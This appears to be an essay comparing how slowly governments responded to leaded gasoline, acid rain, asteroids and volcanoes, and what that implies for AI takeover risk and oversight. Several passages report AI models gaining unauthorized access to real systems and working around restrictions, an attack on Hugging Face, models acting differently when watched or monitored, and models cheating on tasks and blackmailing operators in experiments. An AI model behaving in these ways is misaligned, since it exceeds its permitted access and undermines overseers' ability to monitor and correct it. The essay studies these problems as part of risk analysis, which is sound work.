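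The total also includes lead from paint, pipes and food, though gasoline was the largest source for most of the period. But it leaves out everyone born before 1940, everyone who had died by 2015 and everyone outside the United States. Blood tests also tend to miss some of the lead that children absorb over several years. The figure of 824 million is best treated as a rough measure of the damage rather than a count of what an earlier ban would have saved.

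In December 2024 the same researchers published a similar estimate for mental health. According to Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health*, they combined records of blood lead and gasoline use with earlier findings on lead and psychiatric symptoms, then added up the "mental illness points" Americans had gained from leaded gasoline. The article reports that lead reduced the well-being of 151 million Americans, and that Generation X, born from 1965 to 1980, fared worst. Aaron Reuben compared the effect on most people to a low-grade fever, which makes life a little harder but doesn't send them to a doctor. Both estimates assume that lead caused the problems associated with it. That assumption is safer for IQ, where the relationship between dose and effect is well established.

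Even a one-year delay could harm many children. The EPA expected its 1985 rule to protect about 171,000 children in 1986. By then refiners were already using much less lead than in 1970, so a year's delay in the 1960s probably did more harm.

### The cost of delay for acid rain and asteroids

Nobody seems to have calculated how many deaths the delay over acid rain caused, but a rough estimate is possible. The estimates of the program's health benefits correspond to about 8,000 to 17,000 deaths prevented each year, and the EPA has given a higher range of 20,000 to 50,000. Suppose Congress had passed the same law in 1983, when Reagan's own panel recommended cutting emissions, and everything afterward had happened seven years sooner. Seven more years of the full benefit would have prevented between 56,000 and 350,000 deaths. This estimate ignores changes in population and in the rest of the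 economy.

For asteroids, the absence of a disaster tells us almost nothing about whether NASA acted in time. An asteroid more than a kilometer across hits Earth about once every 600,000 years. The chance of an impact in the 28 years since the search began was therefore

28 / 600,000 ≈ 1 in 21,000

whether or not anyone was looking. If the program were useless, the chance of seeing no impact in that time would still be 99.995 percent. If it were perfect, the chance would be 100 percent. An observation that is almost equally likely in both cases cannot distinguish between them.

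The share of asteroids NASA has found is better evidence, and so is whether anyone could deflect one headed for Earth. NASA's delay in finding the smaller ones has probably killed no one, but only because none of them happened to be headed here.

### Prescient actions and late lessons

Two research projects have looked for patterns in how early people respond to dangers. AI Impacts, a group that studies questions about the future of AI, wanted to know whether anyone had ever dealt with a severe, complex problem decades in advance and with little chance to learn from mistakes. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) reviewed 20 possible cases and rated them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria:

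| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| How many years before the threat people acted | 20 |
| How little feedback they had while developing a solution | 10 |
| How complex a prediction the solution required | 5 |
| How new the threat was | 3 |
| How severe the threat was | 2 |
| How little concern other scientists showed | 2 |
| How specific the solution was to that threat | 2 |

The overall score is the weighted average of the ratings. The first two criteria account for about two thirds of the total weight of 44.

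The standard of comparison was Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to keep the research secret. He scored 7.24, and no other case scored higher. Patterson's campaign against lead scored 3.74, the second lowest of the 19 cases that received a score. AI Impacts set it aside because the problem already existed, the solution was fairly simple, and the main obstacles were political.

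Rick Korzekwa rated all the cases alone, spending about half an hour on each, and acknowledged that the ratings were uncertain. His high estimates were on average 80 percent above his low ones, and with the high estimates more than half the cases would have scored above Szilard, so the order near the top of the list means very little. Patterson's low score is more secure, since lead was plainly everywhere by 1965.

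Henderson would have been a better test than Patterson. He warned about leaded gasoline when it had been on sale for two years, and he described harm that would take decades to become obvious. He would probably have scored well above Patterson, but he failed. AI Impacts wanted to know whether past problems went unsolved because nobody tried to prevent them or because the attempts did not work, and lead belongs in the second group. The survey did not cover acid rain or asteroids, but preparing for severe solar storms, which are also rare and could come at any time, scored 6.74.

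The European Environment Agency's two collections of "late lessons", published in 2001 and 2013, examine whether authorities acted after being warned. The first has 14 case studies, and the second added others, including lead in petrol, mercury and DDT. The agency calls leaded petrol a widely accepted tragedy.

Korzekwa and the European agency both criticized the response to leaded gasoline, but for different reasons. Korzekwa rated Patterson lower for coming to the problem late, while the agency blamed governments for ignoring people who had warned about it earlier. The agency's criticism is more relevant to AI, which has had many early warnings.

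### How much time AI may allow

Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, thinks there may be very little time. Wells reports that in his Toronto lectures that November, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview a week later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk of a takeover within the next year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down.

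Christiano was speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He admits that few people share this view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

If he is right about the timing, even the asteroid lag is too long. Let h be the chance of a takeover in any one year, and L the number of years before governments or companies respond effectively. If h stays constant, then

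chance that the takeover comes first = 1 − (1 − h)^L

The table applies this to the three historical lags:

| Lag | h = 10% | h = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years (asteroids) | 47% | 6% |
| 16 years (acid rain) | 81% | 15% |
| 48 years (lead) | 99% | 38% |

The left-hand column is, if anything, too optimistic for Christiano's view. A constant 10 percent a year comes to only 27 percent over three years, well below 50 percent. But the delay began before November 2026. Christiano published his account of a slow-rolling catastrophe in 2019, and others had already been worried for years. Counting from 2019, a lag as long as the one for acid rain would end in 2035.

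If Kapoor and colleagues are right that slow organizational change will limit AI's effects, governments will have more time to respond. They agree that slowing AI down can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI systems that are already widely available.

This view is more hopeful, but it does not make a long lag safe. Whatever makes organizations such as hospitals and law firms slow to adopt AI may also make government regulators slow to control it. The right-hand column of the table shows that a response as slow as the one to lead would be dangerous even at an illustrative yearly risk of only 1 percent.

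The two sides also differ about where the danger would come from. Slow adoption offers little protection if a system could escape its developers' control before anyone else uses it. Christiano thinks this is possible, and that a system trained entirely inside a data center could still be too capable for people to control. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do the open-ended research that would produce such a system so quickly. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected AI agents' papers. Christiano points to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. These findings are compatible, because a mathematical proof is much easier to check than a research paper. The two sides disagree about how soon AI's success in mathematics will carry over to open-ended research.

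### When a late response still helps

For lead, a late response was much better than none. About 149 million of the Americans alive in 2015 were born in 1981 or later. If each had lost 5.7 IQ points, as people born in the early 1970s did, they would have lost about 850 million points, more than the actual total for Americans of all ages. Most of that loss did not happen, but the phaseout came too late for people who had already grown up. McFarland and colleagues expect Americans alive in 2030 to have lost 709 million points to lead.

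Only some of the damage from acid rain has healed. The average pH of rain and snow at Hubbard Brook rose from 4.2 in the mid-1960s to 5.1 in 2016–17, almost its natural level, according to Driscoll and Fakharaei. Red spruce trees in the Northeast are growing much faster again, partly because winters are warmer. Sugar maples do not appear to be recovering.

A late response to asteroids is as valuable as an early one if it comes before the impact, and the same is true of an AI takeover. If the risk of takeover were a constant 10 percent a year, a response that took six years would still have a 53 percent chance of coming in time, so it would be a mistake to give up because the ideal moment has passed. After a takeover, there would be no later generation to protect. In a statement on joining OpenAI's board, Christiano warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (quoted in Gibbs,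 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Gradual harm from AI would leave more room for correction, unless the companies that profit from it gain enough influence to block the response.

Governments can also move much faster than the historical lags suggest once they have the legal power and the equipment. In March 1985 the EPA ordered a cut of about 90 percent in the lead allowed in leaded gasoline, and the new limit took effect less than ten months later. Astronomers issued a formal international warning about 2024 YR4 33 days after discovering it. In both cases, people had spent years building the institutions that made a quick response possible. Christiano told Patel that the equivalent institutions for AI are probably not mature enough to notice when things start going wrong and respond appropriately.

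## Whether the danger can be measured before disaster strikes

An institution can respond early to a danger only if it can detect it. The first possible explanation for timely action is that people could measure the harm or its cause, trace it to a source, and track it as the response took effect, all before the worst happened.

Scientists used acidity readings to find where acid rain was falling, and at Hubbard Brook they recorded its decline as power plants cut their emissions. Blood tests showed how much lead Americans had in their blood and how quickly the amount fell when refiners used less of it in gasoline. Astronomers used orbits to identify the few asteroids that might hit Earth and rule out the rest.

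A danger can be measurable long before independent researchers measure it. This was true of lead during the forty years when the industry paid for nearly all the research.

### Volcanoes as a contrast case

Very large volcanic eruptions, like asteroid impacts, can fill the air with enough material to cool the planet and ruin harvests, but governments do far less to prepare for eruptions. Mike Cassidy, a volcanologist, and Lara Mani, an expert on global risks, made this comparison in *Nature* in 2022. According to the University of Cambridge, they put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years at one in six. Eos' *People need to think bigger about volcanic catastrophes* reports that such an eruption would be 10 to 100 times as large as the January 2022 eruption in Tonga, which killed four people and which scientists regard as a near miss.

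The odds come from ancient ice, where large eruptions leave spikes of sulfur. Counting the spikes suggests that an eruption this size happens about once every 625 years, twice as often as scientists had thought. If the chance is the same every year, then

chance of at least one in a century = 1 − (1 − 1/625)^100 ≈ 15%

or about one in seven, close to Cassidy and Mani's figure. Toby Ord's estimate for an asteroid 1 to 10 kilometers across is one in 6,000 per century, so the eruption is about 900 times as likely.

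Scientists also have better evidence of what large eruptions do than of what large asteroid impacts do, because no asteroid a kilometer across has hit Earth in recorded history. The last magnitude 7 eruption, in Indonesia in 1815, killed an estimated 100,000 people nearby and cooled the world by about a degree, which led to crop failures, famine and epidemics.

Mani compares the effect on the climate to that of a kilometer-wide asteroid, but the eruption would probably kill fewer people. The illustrative toll for a large asteroid is a billion people, about an eighth of humanity today, and the 1815 eruption killed a far smaller share. If the next one killed 10 million, the expected toll over a century would be 15 percent of that, or 1.5 million, compared with about 170,000 for large asteroids before the search began and 8,000 now.

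Yet Mani says that asteroid threats receive hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That figure must include spacecraft, since NASA's search program had a budget of $41 million in 2025. By 2022, volcanologists had spent more than twenty years asking for a satellite of their own, and they sometimes depended on the generosity of private companies for images.

### Measurement or remedy?

Scientists know how often large eruptions happen, but not where the next one will be. They have counted 97 in the past 60,000 years, an average of one every 619 years, and have located only a handful of them. Only 27 percent of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby, and only a third of the seismometer data has reached the global database on volcanic unrest, so the database covers about 9 percent of those eruptions. Cassidy points out on ScienceAlert that scientists have published more studies of Mount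 Etna than of all 160 volcanoes in Indonesia, the Philippines and Vanuatu.

Astronomers can measure the danger from asteroids in a way that scientists cannot yet do for volcanoes, because they can trace it to particular objects. But this difference is partly a result of concern about asteroids. Astronomers had found far fewer of the large ones before Congress told NASA to look for them. Drilling more cores from lakes and the seabed would likewise help scientists locate past eruptions.

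The other obvious explanation is that a spacecraft can push an asteroid aside but nobody can stop an eruption, although NASA began its search in 1998, 24 years before DART showed that deflection would work. No remedy removes the danger from volcanoes, but Cassidy argues in *The world's 'hidden' volcanoes pose the greatest risk for global crisis* that even modest spending on monitoring, early warning and local preparedness could save many lives.

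The contrast shows that knowing the odds of a disaster is not enough to prompt action. It can't show whether tracing the danger or having a remedy matters more, because volcanic threats are both harder to trace and harder to remedy than asteroids. The pollution cases suggest that neither is enough on its own, since engineers had a workable alternative to leaded gasoline from the start, and scientists had traced acid rain to its source 16 years before Congress acted.

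Volcanoes have received a little more attention since 2022. Cassidy and colleagues founded a charity, the Global Volcano Risk Alliance. *Volcanoes, climate shocks, and the next global systemic-risk trigger* (Boyd and Cassidy, 2026) reports on a conference about how large eruptions have disrupted food supplies, trade and politics. But monitoring is still fragile in many regions, especially in small island states and the poorest countries, according to WMO's *Advancing Early Warnings for Volcanic Hazards*.

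### What AI companies measure

AI developers can collect data without waiting for a catastrophe. For example, they test how well their models can break into computers and how much the models speed up research. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in a private version of the same document was just below two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one indicator. The public statement was true, but it would have been more informative to give the figure as "about 2".

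Researchers also have standard tests for many kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

Companies also publish some of their failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. A misconfigured third-party test environment had let the models reach the internet. In a separate test, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. In both cases the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so evaluators could see what they were capable of.

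Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds less serious cases from that October. For instance, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact.

### Evaluators inside the companies

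As with lead in the 1920s, most of this evidence belongs to companies that profit from the product. Two of them have begun letting outsiders examine it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, but that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

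METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR added that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it would not have settled every question.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their own arrangements:

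| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behavior | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
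| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says the access it has is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

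Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The last objection is the most serious, since government bank examiners have authority that a bank cannot revoke. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying them.

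These arrangements are still better than what the public had in the 1920s, when the government's research on leaded gasoline needed the Ethyl company's approval. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions, and Transluce is not accepting payment.

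Evaluators who work inside a company can also see problems that would otherwise stay hidden. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such testing could not have caught the behavior behind a 2026 attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

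### What the tests cannot show

None of these measurements gives a probability of catastrophe that experts agree on. Three centers independently calculated the odds that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, using the same laws of motion. Nobody has equations like that for an AI takeover. There is also no record of past takeovers from which to estimate a rate, the way volcanologists use ice cores to estimate how often eruptions happen. Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds within three years is one informed person's judgment, and other informed people reject it.

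Ordinary testing can't fill the gap, even under ideal conditions. Suppose a system does serious harm in a share p of its tasks. Then

chance that n tests all go well = (1 − p)^n

If an AI system has a 0.03 percent chance of doing serious harm on each task, it has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 10,000 tests without doing any, so a perfect record does not quite rule out a failure rate that high. At that rate, a system that performs a million tasks a day could do serious harm about 300 times a day. Ruling out much rarer failures would take many more tests.

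The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Taking a blood sample doesn't change how lead acts in the body, but Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated or overseen.

AI systems are hardest to test in the situations that matter most. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system could successfully go rogue if it tried. A developer can observe good behavior in safe situations and hope it carries over to dangerous ones, but testing a dangerous situation realistically means giving the system a real chance to go rogue.

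Good behavior may not carry over reliably. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of Anthropic's research on the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has a strong interest in its training working, which makes this evidence more credible.

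Lindsey also expects some forms of monitoring to become less effective. Researchers can often catch problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's researchers are working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. If these don't improve quickly enough, the danger from AI will become harder to measure as it grows, whereas the evidence about lead got better over time.

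### Failures as feedback

Optimists reply that people can fix the failures that tests reveal without knowing the odds of a catastrophe. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten kinds of misbehavior, with AI agents working on one kind at a time. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, and tried to improve the model's scores on safety tests without making it less capable.

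The agents' best methods reduced the misbehavior significantly. They also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse than the agents' best method. This is good evidence that developers can reduce a failure once they can measure it. But the study deliberately used failures with objective tests, so it provides little evidence about problems that people can't score reliably.

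Developers have also learned from real incidents. Anthropic blamed its summer incidents on poor operational security and on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By the end of August it had made several changes in response. But it had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models, so knowing about them was not enough to prevent the incidents.

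Pessimists reply that feedback helps only people who understand what went wrong and survive to use it. *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line, and six of the seven crews they later sent to land on the Moon did so. An AI company, by contrast, retrains a misbehaving model until the behavior becomes rare, without learning exactly what caused it.

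That criticism is less true than it was in August 2025. Lindsey's team now investigates the causes of particular incidents, partly by studying what a model was "thinking" when it acted. But Lindsey presents this as a growing need, not as a solved problem.

The more worrying argument is that people may not recover from the first serious failure of a very capable system. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in their supplement that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Earlier failures may look too minor to alarm anyone, and a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

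Neither side can settle this with current data. If stronger systems have the same faults as weaker ones, fixing the faults early will help even without a large warning shot. Chen and colleagues' success with larger models is some evidence that they do. But none of those models was in a position to take over, and the pessimists are concerned with models that would be.

### When warning shots have led to action

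Past disasters have had very different effects on international policy:

| Event | International result |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | No treaty, but voluntary safety reviews from 1982 |
| Announcement of the ozone hole, 1985 | The Montreal Protocol in 1987 |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Two treaties within five months |
| SARS outbreak, 2003 | Stronger reporting rules in 2005, under existing health regulations |
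| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | A nonbinding action plan |
| COVID-19 pandemic | A pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States |

A clear cause and damage that crossed borders explain the pattern better than the size of the disaster does. Chernobyl had both. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days after the explosion, and under pressure from Sweden, the Soviet Union admitted that there had been an accident. At Three Mile Island little radiation escaped, so other governments treated the accident as an American problem. COVID-19 killed by far the most people, but it led to an agreement only after more than three years of negotiation, and the continuing dispute over its origin has made cooperation harder.

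Preparation mattered as well. Before Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the Soviet Union and Western countries as members, and staff who could draft a treaty on nuclear accidents. When the ozone hole appeared, the United Nations already had a forum for negotiations and industry was developing substitutes for CFCs. This fits the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when a pressing problem, a workable solution and favorable politics come together. But we can't tell from six famous cases how often such preparation succeeds, and Fukushima may have led to less change partly because the Chernobyl treaties already existed.

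A warning shot can also draw attention to the wrong danger, as the refinery deaths of 1924 did. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a similar case in their supplement. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that they had to build more powerful AI quickly to defend against the next one.

The same supplement cites the invasion of Iraq as an example of a drastic response to a shock. The Iraqi government had little to do with the September 11 attacks, but some American officials already wanted to overthrow it and used the attacks as an opportunity. On this view, a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials already wanted the ban.

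An AI disaster may be harder to trace than radioactive fallout. If an AI system caused a power failure, investigators might have to work out whether the fault lay with the model, the company that deployed it or someone who misused it. No international body for AI has the expertise and standing that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 1986.

### What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 changed

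By August 2025, AI models had cheated on programming tasks, tried to blackmail their operators in experiments, and encouraged delusions in vulnerable users. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement calls the world's response "a collective shrug". That is a little unfair, because many of the worst examples came from artificial laboratory tests, whose meaning people could reasonably doubt.

The incidents of 2026 involved real computer systems, and companies responded more strongly. NPR reports that Altman promised evaluators access after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people in the field. But Mowshowitz describes the promise as a response to a similar pledge by Anthropic, so competition for public trust may have mattered as much as the attack. That September, Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors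 or evaluators.

These changes are mostly to the companies' own policies. OpenAI presented its November program as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Its spokesperson told NPR that the company expected to deepen its work with the evaluators over time, and Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027.

The evaluators' findings may influence lawmakers more than the incidents did. After METR's report on Anthropic, some people in the field called for new regulation of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors on their own.

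## What prevention costs and who pays

Governments that can measure a danger may still leave it alone because removing it costs too much or the people who would pay can block the attempt. People also often explain timely action by saying that prevention was affordable. This can mean that prevention cost little compared with the harm, that a substitute for the harmful product existed, or that the people who stood to lose were few, compensated or divided.

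A rule can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, keeping lead out of gasoline in 1925 would probably have saved the country much more than it cost, even though it would have devastated the Ethyl Corporation's business.

The low cost of prevention relative to the harm does little to explain when governments acted. Nobody knew in 1990 how far the benefits of the sulfur dioxide program would exceed its cost, so Congress can't have been responding to that ratio. The harm from leaded gasoline probably outweighed its benefits for decades before EPA economists calculated the costs and benefits in 1985. The asteroid search was so cheap that cost should hardly have mattered, yet NASA took 17 years to commit to the space telescope the search needed.

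### Concentrated costs and scattered benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson tried to explain the politics of a rule by asking who pays for it and who gains. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups, traces the idea to his 1980 book on regulation. Wilson distinguished four kinds of politics:

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics, such as unions against employers over workplace safety | Client politics, such as price supports for sugar growers |
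| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics, such as limits on sulfur or lead | Majoritarian politics, such as asteroid defense |

When costs are concentrated and benefits are scattered, the losers have a much stronger reason to organize. Suppose a rule would cost ten companies $100 million each and bring 250 million people $200 each. The benefits are $50 billion, or 50 times the cost. If a company can lower the rule's chances by 2 percentage points by spending $1 million on lobbying, it can expect to save

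0.02 × $100 million = $2 million

and the lobbying pays for itself. If a citizen's letter to Congress raises the chances by one in ten million, the writer can expect to gain

$200 / 10,000,000 = 0.002 cents

which doesn't cover the stamp.

This pattern describes leaded gasoline well until about 1970. GM and its partners expected large profits, while the harm was spread over everyone who breathed city air. It also fits acid rain in the 1980s, when a few Midwestern states would have paid for most of the cuts. The textbook chapter advises opponents of a popular rule to call for more study until the public loses interest. Critics accused the Reagan administration of doing this.

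But Congress and the EPA eventually acted on both pollutants, so the account is incomplete if it means that organized groups that stand to lose from regulation always block it. Wilson did not think they always do. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students to study government agencies because he thought economists were wrong about how easily industries capture their regulators.

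Melnick's 1998 essay *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* explains how scattered beneficiaries can win. Environmental groups founded around 1970 survived on small donations from people who wanted to save the earth and on staff willing to work for low pay. A Sierra Club employee said of industry lobbyists, "they're mercenaries and we're true believers". These groups could not organize everyone who would benefit from cleaner air, but they could threaten to tell voters how their representatives had voted, for example by naming a "Dirty Dozen" with the worst environmental records. Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson had no such organization behind them in 1925, but by 1973 the Natural Resources Defense Council could get a court to make the EPA decide about lead.

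The textbook chapter raises a different problem with Wilson's scheme, which is that politicians partly decide who bears the costs. The chapter therefore sorts policies by which side has organized. The 1990 law supports this criticism, since Congress chose who would pay when it divided up the allowances.

### Compensating the losers or dividing them

According to a VoxEU column summarizing work by Chan, Stavins and colleagues, free allowances for Midwestern power companies were essential to passing the 1990 law. Joskow and Schmalensee found, however, that the dirtiest states received fewer allowances than they would have under plausible alternatives. The two findings are compatible because a utility that received free allowances was much better off than one that had to buy them all at auction, even if Congress treated other utilities more generously. Schmalensee and Stavins think that utilities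 and their customers' representatives would have strongly opposed an auction. Coal miners had no such protection, because the Senate rejected the generous aid that Byrd proposed for them.

Regulators can also win if an industry splits, as oil refiners did over lead. Melnick calls such alliances "Baptists and bootleggers", a phrase from the economist Bruce Yandle. Both groups support laws that close bars on Sundays, Baptists for moral reasons and bootleggers because the laws shut down their competition. American makers of ozone-destroying chemicals endorsed the Montreal Protocol once they realized that scarcity would raise their profits, though Congress later taxed the windfall away. Wansley (2015) argues that the best strategy is sometimes "to fight fire with fire" when powerful interest groups oppose a rule in the public interest.

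Melnick warns against giving too much credit to the bootleggers, the companies that gain from regulation. Few of them campaign for it, and fewer still get what they want without help from a broader movement. The refiners fit this description. They resisted the limits on lead for years and went to court only to defend a rule the EPA had already written. Such allies may also demand a worse rule. In 1977, environmentalists joined with Eastern coal interests and got the scrubber requirement, which cost more and cleaned the air less than obvious alternatives would have.

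### The carbon bill

Congress later considered the same approach for carbon dioxide. In 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill that would have capped emissions across the economy and let companies trade permits. The Senate abandoned its own version in July 2010.

Cost is the obvious explanation. A power plant can burn low-sulfur coal, but there is no low-carbon coal, and nearly every business depends on fossil fuels. The country was also in a deep recession. Opponents called the bill "cap-and-tax". President Obama's first budget may have helped them, because it assumed that the government would auction every permit instead of giving some away.

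But cost does not explain how members voted. The bill won 83 percent of House Democrats and 4 percent of Republicans, whereas 87 percent of House Republicans had voted for the Clean Air Act amendments in 1990. If members had voted according to what the bill would cost their districts, Republicans from places with little coal would have split from those with a lot, but almost none did. As recently as 2007, John McCain, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama had all supported a carbon market. By 2010, McCain faced a primary challenge from the right and had become a solid conservative.

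Schmalensee and Stavins blame the bill's failure on polarization, which they trace partly to primary elections and safe districts. They favor carbon markets, and Schmalensee helped prepare the 1990 proposal, so they have some reason to blame politics instead of the policy. The Republican votes support their explanation, but cost better explains why some Democrats, including some from coal states, voted no. The bill had passed the House by seven votes and could not pass the Senate with both groups opposed.

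A high cost does not always stop prevention, as Europe's carbon market shows. The European Union launched the market in 2005, and Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, reports that the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent. Other climate policies contributed to that fall. Governments also issued so many permits at first that the price crashed, so the market imposed little burden on companies in its early years. Regulators tightened the cap later.

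### Lead in airplanes and house paint

Small airplanes with piston engines still burn leaded gasoline. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), about 175,000 active aircraft used 180 million gallons of it in 2023, or roughly 1,000 gallons each. The agency has supported research on unleaded fuels since the early 1990s. A testing program that began in 2014 found that no unleaded fuel could meet both the specification for leaded fuel and the requirements of every engine.

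Three unleaded fuels are competing to replace it. AIN (2026), an aviation news outlet, reports that one, G100UL, has FAA approval for all of these engines. A second, 100R, is not yet approved for high-performance engines, although the FAA added more than 1,200 engine models to the fuel's approval list in July (Walsh 2026, in *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas*). The makers of the third, UL100, are still waiting for approval.

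The FAA's final plan, published on July 30, 2026, keeps the goal of eliminating leaded fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. But the agency will not set a detailed schedule for the national changeover until about late 2027 (Ryan 2026, *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*). The FAA's deputy administrator has called the timetable aggressive (Ryan 2026, *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*). None of the three producers supports mixing its fuel with a rival's, so a pilot might land somewhere that sells only a different fuel from the one in the tank. Ryan (2026), in *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others*, adds that nobody knows what modifying the aircraft will cost or who will pay.

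The lack of a substitute is a good explanation for the delay in removing lead from aircraft fuel for most of this period. Leaded aircraft fuel also does less harm than leaded car fuel did, since cars burned about 500 times as much gasoline in 1970. But the government did much less to force a solution for aircraft. It gave oil refiners deadlines for reducing lead in car gasoline in 1973, and some had already begun investing in anticipation. It did not formally find that lead from aircraft endangers public health until 2023. A substitute may arrive late partly because nobody has been required to find one.

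Having a substitute isn't enough to end leaded fuel sales, either. Montgomery-Gibbs Executive Airport in San Diego offers unleaded fuel but still sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel over two years (Walsh, *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales*, 2026). A 2024 law requires airports that sold leaded fuel in 2022 to keep doing so until the end of 2030, or until a replacement meets certain criteria. An airport that wants to offer unleaded fuel must therefore be able to supply both, as the National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) notes. The rule protects pilots whose planes can't yet use anything else, but it leaves people near airports breathing lead. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, objected that the FAA's draft plan barely mentioned the health damage further delay would cause.

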